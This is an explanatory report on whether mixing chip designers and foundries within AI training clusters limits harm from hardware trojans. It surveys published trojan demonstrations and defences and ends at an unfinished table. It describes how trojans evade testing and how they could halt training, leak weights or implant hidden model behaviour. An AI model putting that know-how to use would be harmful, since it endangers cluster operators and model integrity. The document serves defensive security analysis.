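# Mixing accelerator, switch and foundry suppliers within one AI training cluster as a defence against hardware trojans

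## How a training cluster is built and what a foundry-level trojan could do to it

Large AI models are trained on clusters of thousands of computers that work on a single calculation for weeks or months. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips built for the matrix multiplications of AI, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Other chips move data between the accelerators. The companies that design these chips usually send the finished design to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips for others, and someone at the foundry could in principle alter the chip. A hidden malicious change to a chip is called a hardware trojan, and one added during fabrication without the designer's knowledge is a foundry-level trojan.

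A cluster usually holds many thousands of copies of a few chip models, so a single trojan could be in most of its machines. Mixing suppliers is a possible defence. The operator buys accelerators and network chips from several designers and foundries and uses them together on the same training run, in the hope that no single trojan reaches the whole cluster. Whether this helps depends on how the chips work together and on what the trojan does.

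### The parts of a cluster

The first reason a single chip is not enough is memory. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (*Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, 2026) ran a model with 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets) on 12,288 NVIDIA GPUs. At two bytes each, those parameters take up 4 terabytes. Training also needs room for intermediate results and bookkeeping, which often brings the total to four to ten times the size of the model, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the traffic that training generates. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*), so holding one copy of the model in training, at 16 to 40 terabytes, would take between 56 and 139 of them. Each GPU's memory consists of layers of chips stacked in the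 same package as the computing chip, close enough to deliver 22 terabytes per second.

The next unit up is the server or rack, where a scale-up network joins the accelerators with links so fast that they can share memory. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, for example, has 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 CPUs and NVIDIA's own scale-up network, NVLink. It also contains network interface cards (NICs), which connect a server or accelerator to the wider cluster. The scale-out network begins outside the rack, and for this NVIDIA offers both Ethernet and InfiniBand, a specialised type of network. The scale-up and scale-out networks both depend on switch chips, which forward traffic from one link to another. In this product, NVIDIA designs the accelerators, the NICs and the switches for both networks.

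In the largest clusters, the scale-out network spans several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs at Meta. One layer of switches serves each rack, a second joins the racks of a zone, and a third joins the zones of a building and connects to its counterparts in other buildings. Relative to the delay between two GPUs in the same rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks in a zone, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. The machines in a zone could send 2.8 times as much traffic as the links leaving it can carry.

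### One training step

Avesani and colleagues work through a deliberately small example, a language model with 128 million parameters in 12 layers, which fits on one accelerator. A training step begins when the server's processor sends the accelerator a mini-batch of text, here 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The accelerator reads the first layer's weights from its stacked memory and multiplies them with the input. The results, called activations, become the input to the second layer, and the process repeats through the last layer. The accelerator then compares the model's predictions with the actual text and works backwards through the layers to compute each weight's gradient, a number that gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error.

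Nothing has to leave the chip up to this point, but other accelerators have been processing different text, and the cluster has to combine the gradients from all of them before any accelerator can update its weights. Gradients moving between accelerators in the same rack cross the scale-up network and its switch chips. When gradients go to another rack, a NIC reads them directly out of the accelerator's memory, cuts them into packets and sends them to the rack's switch. That switch forwards them through further switches to the destination, where a second NIC writes them into the receiving accelerator's memory. This technique, called remote direct memory access (RDMA), is fast because neither server's processor has to handle the data. The accelerators then add up the gradients, adjust their weights and start on the next mini-batch.

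The same technique raises a security concern because it lets a NIC, whose ordinary job is to send data elsewhere, read an accelerator's memory. Switch chips have no such access, though the training traffic passes through them.

### Three ways to divide the work

How often accelerators must exchange data, and how much, depends on how the operator divides the model and the training text among them. There are three basic ways to do this, and large runs usually combine them.

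In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Once per update, all copies must receive the same summed gradient. AllReduce does this by adding up the gradients from all the accelerators and returning the total to each of them. It is a collective operation, meaning a communication step in which many chips combine or share data. For the 128-million-parameter model, the gradient is 256 megabytes.

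A common way to carry out an AllReduce is to arrange the *p* participants in a ring and cut the gradient into *p* pieces. The pieces travel round the ring once while each accelerator adds its own share to what it receives, and then a second time so that everybody gets the finished sums. If the gradient has size *M*, each accelerator sends

2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

bytes, or 448 megabytes for eight accelerators. Every member of the ring therefore adds to other members' partial sums and passes them on. One member that stops holds up the rest, and one that adds wrongly puts its error into every copy of the model.

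Tensor parallelism splits the work inside each layer. Several accelerators each hold a slice of the layer's weights, compute a partial result and then combine their results, again by AllReduce. The payload in the example is smaller, about 50 megabytes of activations, but the basic method needs two AllReduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For 12 layers, that is 48 per mini-batch. With the timings that Avesani and colleagues assume, an AllReduce is needed every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Operators therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism within the scale-up network.

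Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive groups of layers to different accelerators. It uses only point-to-point transfers, not collective operations. Each stage sends its activations to the next, which sends the matching gradients back. In the example, each boundary between stages carries 50 megabytes in each direction per mini-batch. The method's weakness is idle time, because each stage must wait for the previous stage's output and a slow stage delays the rest. Operators reduce the waiting by splitting the mini-batch into smaller portions so that several stages can work at once.

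Current practice blurs these distinctions somewhat. Fan and colleagues treat data and tensor parallelism as special cases of one scheme, in which each accelerator stores only a fraction of the weights and collects the rest from its peers shortly before use. This saves memory but increases traffic to about 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism when there is one mini-batch per update. It also makes accelerators depend on each other for weights as well as gradients.

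### From design to packaged chip

A chip begins as a description in a specialised programming language. The designer writes part of it and licenses other parts from outside firms as ready-made circuit blocks. Software then translates the description into a network of logic gates, and the gates into a layout, the exact geometry of every transistor and wire. The designer sends the layout to the foundry, which turns it into masks, the stencils for printing circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. After a first round of tests, the wafers are cut into individual chips and packaged. For an accelerator, packaging includes joining the computing chip to its memory stacks. The packaged chips are tested again before delivery.

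An attacker could intervene almost anywhere along this path. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reported that in August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue that sorts threats to custom chips into 18 categories of compromise. A companion report covers practices for the lowest of three planned levels of assurance. According to a summary by Rambus, a company that licenses circuit blocks to chip designers, the possible points of compromise run from the design requirements and design software through wafer manufacturing and testing to packaging, delivery and even the user documentation. According to the same summary, the report mainly addresses single-chip packages and leaves multi-chip modules and 3D packaging largely out of scope. That limit matters here because an accelerator with stacked memory is a multi-chip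 package.

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a review of chips that run finished models, notes that an attacker who alters masks works without full knowledge of the design. The foundry has the geometry but hasn't been told what each part is for. But it controls the last step at which anyone can change the silicon itself, and every chip printed from an altered mask carries the alteration. Because a few foundries produce most advanced chips, that could be a great many chips.

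### Trigger and payload

Lee and colleagues describe a trojan as generally having two parts. The trigger is a circuit that detects a rare condition, such as an unusual data value or an unlikely sequence of events. The payload is the circuit that then does the harm. Until the condition occurs, the chip works as its designer intended. Some published trojans have no trigger and are always active, but these are uncommon because ordinary tests would probably reveal their effects.

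A rare trigger can defeat functional testing, in which the tester feeds inputs to a chip and checks the outputs. For example, a trigger might respond only to one particular pair of 32-bit numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ such pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a tester trying a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible for a trigger that requires several rare events in the right order.

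Measuring the chip's power consumption is another option, since extra circuitry draws extra current, but a trojan may need very little extra circuitry. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trojan for specialised AI chips in small devices that increased area and power by as little as 0.01%. The paper excluded commercial GPUs. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, area increased by at most about 0.1%, although power use rose by a few percent in one version. Ordinary variation between healthy chips easily hides the smaller of these differences.

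The remaining option is to inspect the silicon itself. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, in *Evil from Within*, consider this impractical for the trojan they study, partly because they assume that the designer or a supplier of circuit blocks planted it, so no clean design exists for comparison. A foundry-level trojan is somewhat easier to find because the designer can check the photographs against the layout it sent out. But the inspection is expensive and destroys the chip. It also clears only the samples inspected, and a foundry could have altered only some wafers. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the available countermeasures and concluded that no single one gives sufficient protection. Testing can therefore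 lower the probability of a trojan but not bring it to zero, and mixing suppliers would have to address the remaining risk.

### Stop, leak, corrupt

A trojan can affect a cluster's availability, confidentiality or integrity, the three usual divisions of computer security.

- Stop: a trojan halts the accelerators on a date that the attacker chose in advance, and the training run halts with them.
- Leak: a trojan in a NIC copies model weights out of accelerator memory and sends them, hidden in ordinary traffic, to a machine under the attacker's control.
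- Corrupt: a trojan in an accelerator falsifies some multiplications, so that the model comes out worse than it should, or with a hidden behaviour that the attacker wanted.

The last two also appear in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which lists model corruption, backdoor insertion and information extraction as possible results of trojans in GPUs or TPUs. Avesani and colleagues distinguish the backend network, which carries the training traffic, from a frontend network for datasets, saved copies of the model and management. In a well-run cluster, stolen weights have to get from the backend to the frontend network, or leave by some other route, before anyone outside can use them.

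### What researchers have built

The most complete demonstration comes from Warnecke and colleagues, who inserted a trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after purchase. The trojan swaps a few of a model's weights for the attacker's values as they enter the accelerator, while the copy of the model outside stays intact and passes every integrity check. With 30 weights replaced, a traffic-sign recognition system misread about 78% of stop signs bearing the attacker's visual mark as right-of-way signs, while its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The trojan added 0.24% to the size of the circuit and did not slow it down.

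Warnecke and colleagues demonstrated their attack on working hardware, but it was several steps short of a foundry-level trojan in a training cluster. They did not fabricate a custom chip. The change entered through the design files, and the attacker had to obtain the finished model later and load the replacement weights into the device. The accelerator also only ran a model and did not train one. Weights change at every step of training, so replacement values prepared for one version of a model would gradually go out of date. It is unclear how quickly this would happen, though in separate software tests their backdoors still succeeded in 79% to 92% of cases after 20 further rounds of training. They argue that the attack would also work on custom chips such as Google's TPU, which has a similar architecture, but they did not try it.

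*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) assumes a malicious foundry or a malicious supplier of circuit blocks. The attack rearranges connections inside the chip's arithmetic units, without adding a trigger circuit. Every answer stays correct, but certain transistors wear out early, so the chip passes its tests and begins to make errors years later. After four years of simulated operation, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51% for convolutional networks (mostly image models), 26% for graph networks and 14% for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. The simulations used circuit software and mathematical models of ageing, and covered only models that had already been trained. Four years is also a long time in the life of a frontier cluster, so the threat to a training run is probably smaller than these numbers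 suggest.

No foundry-level trojan in a commercial AI chip is publicly known. Amgain and colleagues concede a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving AI accelerators. The documented backdoors they cite were in programmable chips for military use and in secure-boot modules, not in AI accelerators. The absence of cases is only modest evidence of safety, since a dormant trojan produces nothing to observe. Without known cases, nobody can estimate from experience how likely such an attack is, so any defence has to justify its cost against a risk of unknown size.

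### The proposal and its premises

Suppose, then, that an operator fills a cluster with accelerators, NICs and switch chips from several designers and foundries. The argument that this limits the damage from a foundry-level trojan rests on three premises:

1. The suppliers are independent. A trojan in one supplier's chips must not make a trojan in another's likely. Two accelerators with different names on the package fail this condition if the same foundry made both.
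2. Partial compromise does less harm than total compromise. A cluster with trojans in a third of its chips has to be better off than one with trojans in all of them. The answer may differ between stopping, leaking and corrupting, because a thief who wants the weights does not need every NIC.
3. Mixing is workable. Chips from different designers must be able to train one model together, at a tolerable cost in speed and accuracy. They would have to take part in the same collective operations, and where tensor parallelism joins them, they might have to do so every millisecond or two.

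## Arguments and experiments on diversity as a security defence

### The monoculture argument

The idea that mixing suppliers limits damage comes from software. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. The report's publisher was a trade association that had warned of the dangers of software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, and had later urged the European Union to prevent a software "monoculture", in which nearly everyone runs the same program.

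Geer and colleagues start from society's dependence on networked computers for power, air traffic control and banking. Nearly all of these computers ran the same operating system, so an attack that exploited a flaw in one would work on most of the others. The NIMDA and Slammer worms had recently spread very quickly in this way because their targets were so alike. Spare machines protect against random faults, but not against an attack on a flaw they all share. Using more than one kind of machine limits the damage, just as a farmer with several crops doesn't lose them all to one blight. Geer and colleagues did not expect customers to diversify on their own, because Microsoft had made it hard to leave. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry, and that common standards should let the different systems work together.

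Most of this applies to foundry-level trojans. A trojan doesn't have to spread, since the foundry has already put it in every chip, and spare accelerators made from the same masks contain it too. The farming comparison is weaker, because the accelerators in a training run depend on each other at every step, whereas a farmer can sell whatever crop survives and a company can keep using its Linux machines after a Windows worm.

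### The case against diversity

Schneier, one of the seven authors, later doubted the argument. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, patches and firewalls. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. This objection is weak for hardware, because two chips made from the same masks have the same circuits whatever software they run.

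Schneier's other objections apply more directly. Diversity is expensive, and experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. Buyers also have few products to choose from. South American potatoes are resilient because there are hundreds of varieties, but a computer buyer chooses between two operating systems or three makers of routers, and he thought two were little better than one. A network is also roughly as secure as its weakest component, so each additional product gives an attacker another chance.

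Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, went further and called the usual warning about monocultures misleading. They had organised a workshop on a US Air Force plan to put nearly identical software on all new desktop computers, and their report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes three kinds of attack:

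- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can get one configuration right and copy it everywhere.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, and a monoculture makes them worse. The proposed remedy is automated diversity: tools randomly rearrange each copy of a program, for example its layout in memory, so that an attack written for one copy merely crashes another. The protection is only probabilistic, and it turns theft or tampering into an outage.
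- Trust attacks exploit the trust that machines inside a protected group extend to each other. Here diversity helps the attacker, who needs only one way in and can pick the weakest of several products.

A foundry-level trojan is closest to a technology attack. Automated diversity, such as randomised software, might disrupt a trigger that waits for particular values, but it can't remove the trojan circuit. The machines in a training cluster also trust each other, since their NICs can read accelerator memory directly. Adding a second maker of NICs also adds a second set of people who could plant a trojan in one.

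Schneider also describes successful standards as a monoculture, since every product that implements a standard shares its design weaknesses. This poses a problem for the remedy proposed by Geer and colleagues, which depends on standards. But the workshop had no data on which kinds of attack were most common and no accepted way to measure diversity, so its conclusions rest on argument. The best experimental evidence comes from software reliability, a neighbouring field.

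### Programs that fail together

Diversity can mean that an organisation owns several kinds of computer, each doing its own work, or that it has several kinds do the same work and compares the results. A column in Communications of the ACM doubted the value of diversity in operating systems but accepted diversity combined with redundancy as a well-established technique.

The software form of this technique is N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, all the versions run on each input, and the majority answer is used. Two versions are enough to detect a disagreement but not to settle it. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. The method is appealing because independent failures rarely coincide. If two programs each fail independently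 on one input in a thousand, they fail together on one in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the specification for a small anti-missile program, which checks radar data against 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students each wrote the program in Pascal and were told not to discuss it. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out shared mistakes. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

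The programs were individually good: six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. To see how often they should have failed together, let *pᵢ* be the fraction of tests that program *i* failed. If the failures were independent, the probability that no program fails on a given test would be

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If the programs fail independently, each with probability *pᵢ*, and P₀ is the probability that none fails, then the probability P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of *pᵢ*P₀/(1 − *pᵢ*) over all the programs. Two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, which gives about 127 joint failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than independence predicts. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

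Students had independently made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the specification required. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Shared teaching does not seem to explain this, because all the common faults turned up at both universities. The researchers did not blame the specification either, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and in questionnaires the students named much the same parts as difficult.

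The result has held up when the programmers are AI coding agents. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents had written in three languages. It found 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from 387 in a million for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority of their members shared a mistake.

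Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests. They had tested one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience, and didn't claim that the method fails.

### From honest mistakes to sabotage

The main lesson for hardware is that different company names on two chips don't show that the chips are independent, just as separate teams at separate institutions turned out not to be independent. Someone has to look for common causes, which in a mixed cluster might include a shared foundry or a licensed circuit block. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers already do this for ordinary faults by working out how parts could fail together and changing the design accordingly.

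The students made the same errors because the same parts of the problem were hard, but difficulty in designing a component does not cause someone to plant a trojan in it. In this respect, sabotage at two foundries might be more independent than honest error. But an attacker can also create a correlation on purpose. Someone who wants to disrupt a particular cluster, and knows that it contains chips from two makers, has a reason to sabotage both and give both trojans the same trigger.

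The experiment's statistics don't apply to hardware trojans either. A million random tests gave a good estimate of how often each student's program would fail, but they would give no such estimate for a trojan with a rare trigger. *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* describes one example, a "time bomb" that changes a chip's behaviour after a certain number of uses. A defender would instead need the probability that an attacker got into a given supplier, and there are no known cases from which to estimate it.

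Voting also compares only outputs. A chip that returns every correct answer while leaking the data by another route would never lose a vote.

### Processors that check each other

Some engineers have built voting systems from different types of processor. The Boeing 777's flight computer runs its calculations on three types and takes a majority vote to protect against faults. In 2012, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby adapted the idea for the Australian military in *SAFER PATH*, as a defence against trojans. In their design, three processors run the same program in step, and a voting circuit allows a memory access only if at least two of them request it. If all three requests differ, the circuit blocks the access and resets the processors.

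To limit leaks, the program also moves repeatedly from one bank of three processors to another, so that each processor handles only fragments of the data. In a test with an encryption key, no processor had access to more than 32 bits of the expanded key at a time. The voting and switching circuits must be free of trojans, but in the prototype they needed less than half as much logic as a single processor, so making them under trusted conditions may be feasible. All 30 processors in the prototype were identical, however, so it tested the voting and switching but not diversity.

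*Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2013) describes a later version that used three processor types with different instruction sets. The same application was compiled separately for each type. Because the processors executed different instructions at different speeds, the researchers could no longer compare every step. The vote took place only when the program used the shared memory, and the faster processors generally had to wait there for the slower ones. To gain trustworthiness, the researchers accepted a system that was slower, larger and more expensive and that used more power.

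These designs are fairly good at catching falsified results but weaker at protecting secrets, because every processor still works on a fragment of the real data. Trojans in enough of the banks could together collect all of it.

### Myst: a key that no chip holds

In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by never giving any chip the secret. Their device, Myst, is a hardware security module, which stores cryptographic keys and uses them to decrypt messages or sign documents without releasing the keys. The prototype is a circuit board with 120 off-the-shelf smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, with each chip in a group from a different manufacturer. A controller chip passes messages between the smart-card chips and an outside computer, the host.

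The researchers assume a strong attacker who controls some of the chips and can make them work together, can read and alter every message on the board, and may have corrupted the controller. But they trust the people who write the software and set up the device. The keys stay secret as long as at least one chip in each group is uncompromised, and nobody needs to know which one.

The keys come in pairs. The private key is a large number *x*, and the public key is *Y* = *x*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, a structure in which points can be added together. Computing *Y* from *x* is easy, but recovering *x* from *Y* is infeasible for ordinary computers. A group of three generates a pair as follows:

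1. Each chip picks a random number *xᵢ*, which it keeps, and computes *Yᵢ* = *xᵢ*·*G*.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its *Yᵢ*. This short fingerprint commits the chip to the value without revealing it.
3. When every chip has all the hashes, the chips exchange the *Yᵢ* themselves and check them against the hashes. If one doesn't match, they stop.
4. Each chip adds up the results to get the public key, *Y* = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + *Y*₃.

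The matching private key is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ modulo a fixed large number, which means that the sum wraps around like the hours on a clock. No chip ever computes this sum. With a modulus of 101, for example, the shares 17, 52 and 80 would give a key of 48. Someone who knew only the 17 and the 52 could not narrow down the key at all, because each possible third share would give a different key. Myst uses a 256-bit modulus.

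Without the hashes, a malicious third chip could wait for *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, choose a number *z* and announce *z*·*G* − *Y*₁ − *Y*₂ as its own contribution. The three contributions would then add up to *z*·*G*, and the attacker would know the private key, *z*.

The chips can decrypt a message without assembling the key. To encrypt a message *M*, represented as a point on the curve, a sender picks a random number *r* and sends *C*₁ = *r*·*G* and *C*₂ = *M* + *r*·*Y*. Each chip computes −*xᵢ*·*C*₁ from its own share *xᵢ* and returns the result to the host. The three results add up to −*r*·*Y*, so when the host adds them to *C*₂, only *M* remains. To sign a message, each chip computes part of the signature with its own share, and the host adds the parts.

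The chips decrypt and sign in parallel without exchanging messages, so larger groups are hardly slower. Mavroudis and colleagues measured 119 milliseconds for a decryption and 517 for a signature with groups of up to ten chips, less than 1% more than for a single chip. The signature figure excludes a 169-millisecond preparatory step that the host can run in advance. Key generation slows down more as the group grows because the chips have to exchange messages. Each additional chip adds about 90 milliseconds, and a group of ten takes nearly twice as long as one chip.

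The 1% figure also leaves out the extra hardware, because it measures only delay. The whole board managed 315 decryptions per second. At 119 milliseconds per decryption, its 120 chips working separately could in principle have managed about 1,000, so the protection takes up roughly two-thirds of the board's capacity.

### The formula and its assumptions

For a group whose chips come from *k* foundries, Mavroudis and colleagues give the probability of security as

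Pr[secure] = 1 − Pr[error]ᵏ

where Pr[error] is the probability that any one foundry's chip is compromised or faulty. If that is 10%, a single chip is secure with a probability of 90% and a group of three with 99.9%. The cost rises in proportion to *k*, while the risk falls exponentially.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the compromises are independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a common cause compromises all three chips. The risk is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1³, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times what the formula gives. Adding more suppliers that share the same common cause would not bring the risk below 1%.

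The Myst paper rules this out by assuming that the chips come from many vendors and plants and that the adversary can't breach every supply chain. This is plausible for smart cards, since the paper lists five manufacturers with their own foundries, including Infineon, NXP and Samsung, and there are other independent plants. Far fewer foundries can make an advanced accelerator. The paper also concedes that someone who buys finished chips can't easily estimate Pr[error]. In addition, all the chips in Myst run software that implements the same protocols, so a mistake in this code or in the cryptographic parameters could defeat the whole group even if the chips themselves differ.

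The formula covers whether keys are kept and used safely, not whether the device keeps running. Decryption needs a response from all three chips, so any one of them can block it by not responding. Every group has the same mix of manufacturers, so a trojan in one manufacturer's chips could halt all 40 groups. An operator could divide the key so that any two of the three shares are enough. The group could then still decrypt if one chip didn't respond, but two colluding chips could reconstruct the key. Mavroudis and colleagues chose secrecy because they judged that a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks information. The formula would have to change for a training cluster, where one compromised supplier may be enough to cause a leak.

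### What training lacks

Myst's protection depends on holding secrets only in shares, each of which looks like a random number and is useless without the others. Someone who steals two of its three shares still can't decrypt anything. An accelerator, however, can't compute without the actual weights. Under tensor parallelism, each accelerator holds only a slice of every layer, but that slice is readable, so someone who steals a third of the weights has a third of the model.

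The chips also have to be able to do the work jointly without too much overhead. Decryption can be split so that each chip does its part alone, since *x*₁·*C* + *x*₂·*C* + *x*₃·*C* equals (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)·*C*. Neural networks alternate multiplications with steps that can't be split this way, such as the common step of replacing negative numbers with zero. If two chips hold 3 and −5 as shares of −2, the correct result is 0, but the chips working alone would get 3 and 0, which add up to 3. To get the right answer, they would have to exchange messages for every such value in every layer. In Myst, a single round of hashes and a single round of public values nearly doubled the time for key generation in a group of ten. Myst also handles only a few hundred requests per second, while an accelerator in a training run performs many trillions of multiplications in the same time.

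## Where the suppliers of a mixed cluster still overlap

In April 2026 about 133 companies were developing or selling AI chips, according to an industry count that DIGITIMES (2026) cited. Their leading foundry was the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A buyer can therefore choose among many brands and still depend on one manufacturer. Chips of different brands can also share suppliers other than the foundry.

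### Layers of independence

Two chips are independent at a layer of production if no organisation does that layer's work for both. They can be independent at one layer and share a supplier at another, so a comparison has to cover every layer at which somebody could alter either chip.

At the design stage, a malicious employee could put a trojan anywhere in the chip, with full knowledge of what each circuit does, but would reach only their own company's products. Buying from two designers therefore stops one employee from compromising every chip, unless one designer builds the other's circuits into its own chip. Amazon may soon do this. Jander (2025) reported in *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* that Amazon plans to integrate its accelerators with NVLink Fusion, NVIDIA's programme for opening its scale-up network to other companies' chips. A trojan in any circuits NVIDIA supplied would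 then be in both companies' accelerators.

Cloud companies that design their own accelerators usually hire a design-services partner, which helps turn the logic into a layout and often supplies the circuits at the chip's edge. According to the market-research firm TrendForce (2025), Google led the design of one TPU generation while the Taiwanese company MediaTek handled the input-output module. An attacker at such a partner could change the layout shortly before it goes to the foundry. Few companies do this work. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) forecasts that MediaTek will have 26% of the market for custom AI server chips by 2028, second to Broadcom. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reported that Broadcom is involved in the accelerators of all the largest cloud companies.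 Broadcom also sells switch chips, so its engineers could have worked on both the accelerators and the network of a cluster that looks mixed.

Licensed circuit blocks are harder to trace because the finished chip doesn't carry the licensor's name. The most exposed example is the SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), which converts data from many slow parallel wires into one very fast stream and back. *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) describes a switch chip from the American designer Marvell with 512 SerDes circuits around its edge, each carrying 200 gigabits per second. All the network traffic through the switch passes through these circuits. A trojan in one could easily cut a link, but falsifying traffic unnoticed would be harder because the trojan would also have to correct the packets' checksums. Some companies, including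 Marvell, develop their own SerDes, but others license it from specialists such as Synopsys or Cadence, often as a finished layout that the buyer can't easily inspect.

Synopsys and Cadence also sell design software, and together with Siemens they supply most of what the industry uses. A sabotaged tool could in principle add a circuit to chips from every designer, so an attack at this layer has the widest reach. It would also be difficult, because the tool would have to find a useful place for the circuit in a design its saboteur had never examined, and designers routinely check that the gates still match the original description. Designers can add diversity cheaply by using a rival vendor's software for that check.

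The foundry can alter every copy of a chip that it prints from a photomask. Masks would count as a separate layer if an outside firm made them, but the largest foundries make most masks for their advanced processes in-house.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an accelerator, has its own suppliers. Each stack sits on a base die, a chip that connects the layers of memory to the accelerator. Every weight and gradient stored in the stack passes through this die, so a trojan there could change a weight on its way to the accelerator. The die has no network connection, so the trojan would probably need a second one in another chip to leak anything. Memory makers produced their own base dies up to the HBM3E generation. TSMC makes SK Hynix's HBM4 base dies, while Samsung uses its own foundry. TSMC may therefore have made part of the memory as well as the accelerator.

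Someone at the packager could swap a component or add a small one, and would have physical access to every connection between the computing chip and its memory. An extra chip is much larger than a few extra transistors, so it would be more likely to show up on an X-ray.

Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, is the only layer the supplier can still change after delivery. A malicious update with a valid signature could halt every device of one brand within hours. Mixing accelerators would not help if the update targeted the server's management controller, a small chip that can switch the machine off remotely. One Taiwanese designer, ASPEED, supplies most of these controllers.

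A single chip depends on all these organisations, and an attacker needs access to only one. If there were nine and each independently had, say, a 1% chance of harbouring an attacker, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. Adding suppliers to the same chip therefore increases the risk. Diversity helps when some chips come entirely through one chain of suppliers and others entirely through another.

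### Who makes what in late 2026

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by August 2025 the company had designed six new chips for its Rubin generation and sent them all to TSMC, according to TrendForce (2025). They were the GPU, a CPU, the NVLink switch, a network chip, a network switch and a chip for optical links. In its annual report for fiscal year 2026, NVIDIA named both TSMC and Samsung among its foundries, without saying which products each one makes.

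AMD lists TSMC as the maker of its rival accelerator, the MI455X, which combines parts made on 2nm and 3nm processes. These labels identify generations of technology and no longer measure the transistors (Albertson, 2026, *AI architectures advance as Marvell powers data centers*). Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) introduces an accelerator that runs finished models and is also built on TSMC's 3nm process.

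The evidence for Google and Amazon comes from the press. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* says the TPU 8t, Google's training chip, uses TSMC's 3nm family of processes. According to heise online, the computing parts are apparently 2nm, but it also names TSMC as the manufacturer. TrendForce's *Amazon's Next-gen AI Training Chip Trainium3 to Debut by 2025* (2024) says that TSMC reportedly makes the 3nm Trainium3 and that Amazon's design partners for the chip are Marvell and the Taiwanese firm Alchip.

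Most of these accelerators use CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging a computing chip and its memory side by side. Notebookcheck reported a version called CoWoS-L for Rubin. TrendForce expected AMD's MI455X to use CoWoS-L too, along with SoIC, TSMC's method of stacking computing chips (*AMD Unveils MI455X Targeting Nvidia Rubin; TSMC 2nm, CoWoS-L Demand Seen Rising*, 2026). TSMC is short of CoWoS-L capacity. According to AI Gossip (2026), an investors' news feed and so a weak source, part of the work therefore goes to ASE, an independent packaging company.

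| Accelerator | Designer (design partner) | Foundry and process | Packaging and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
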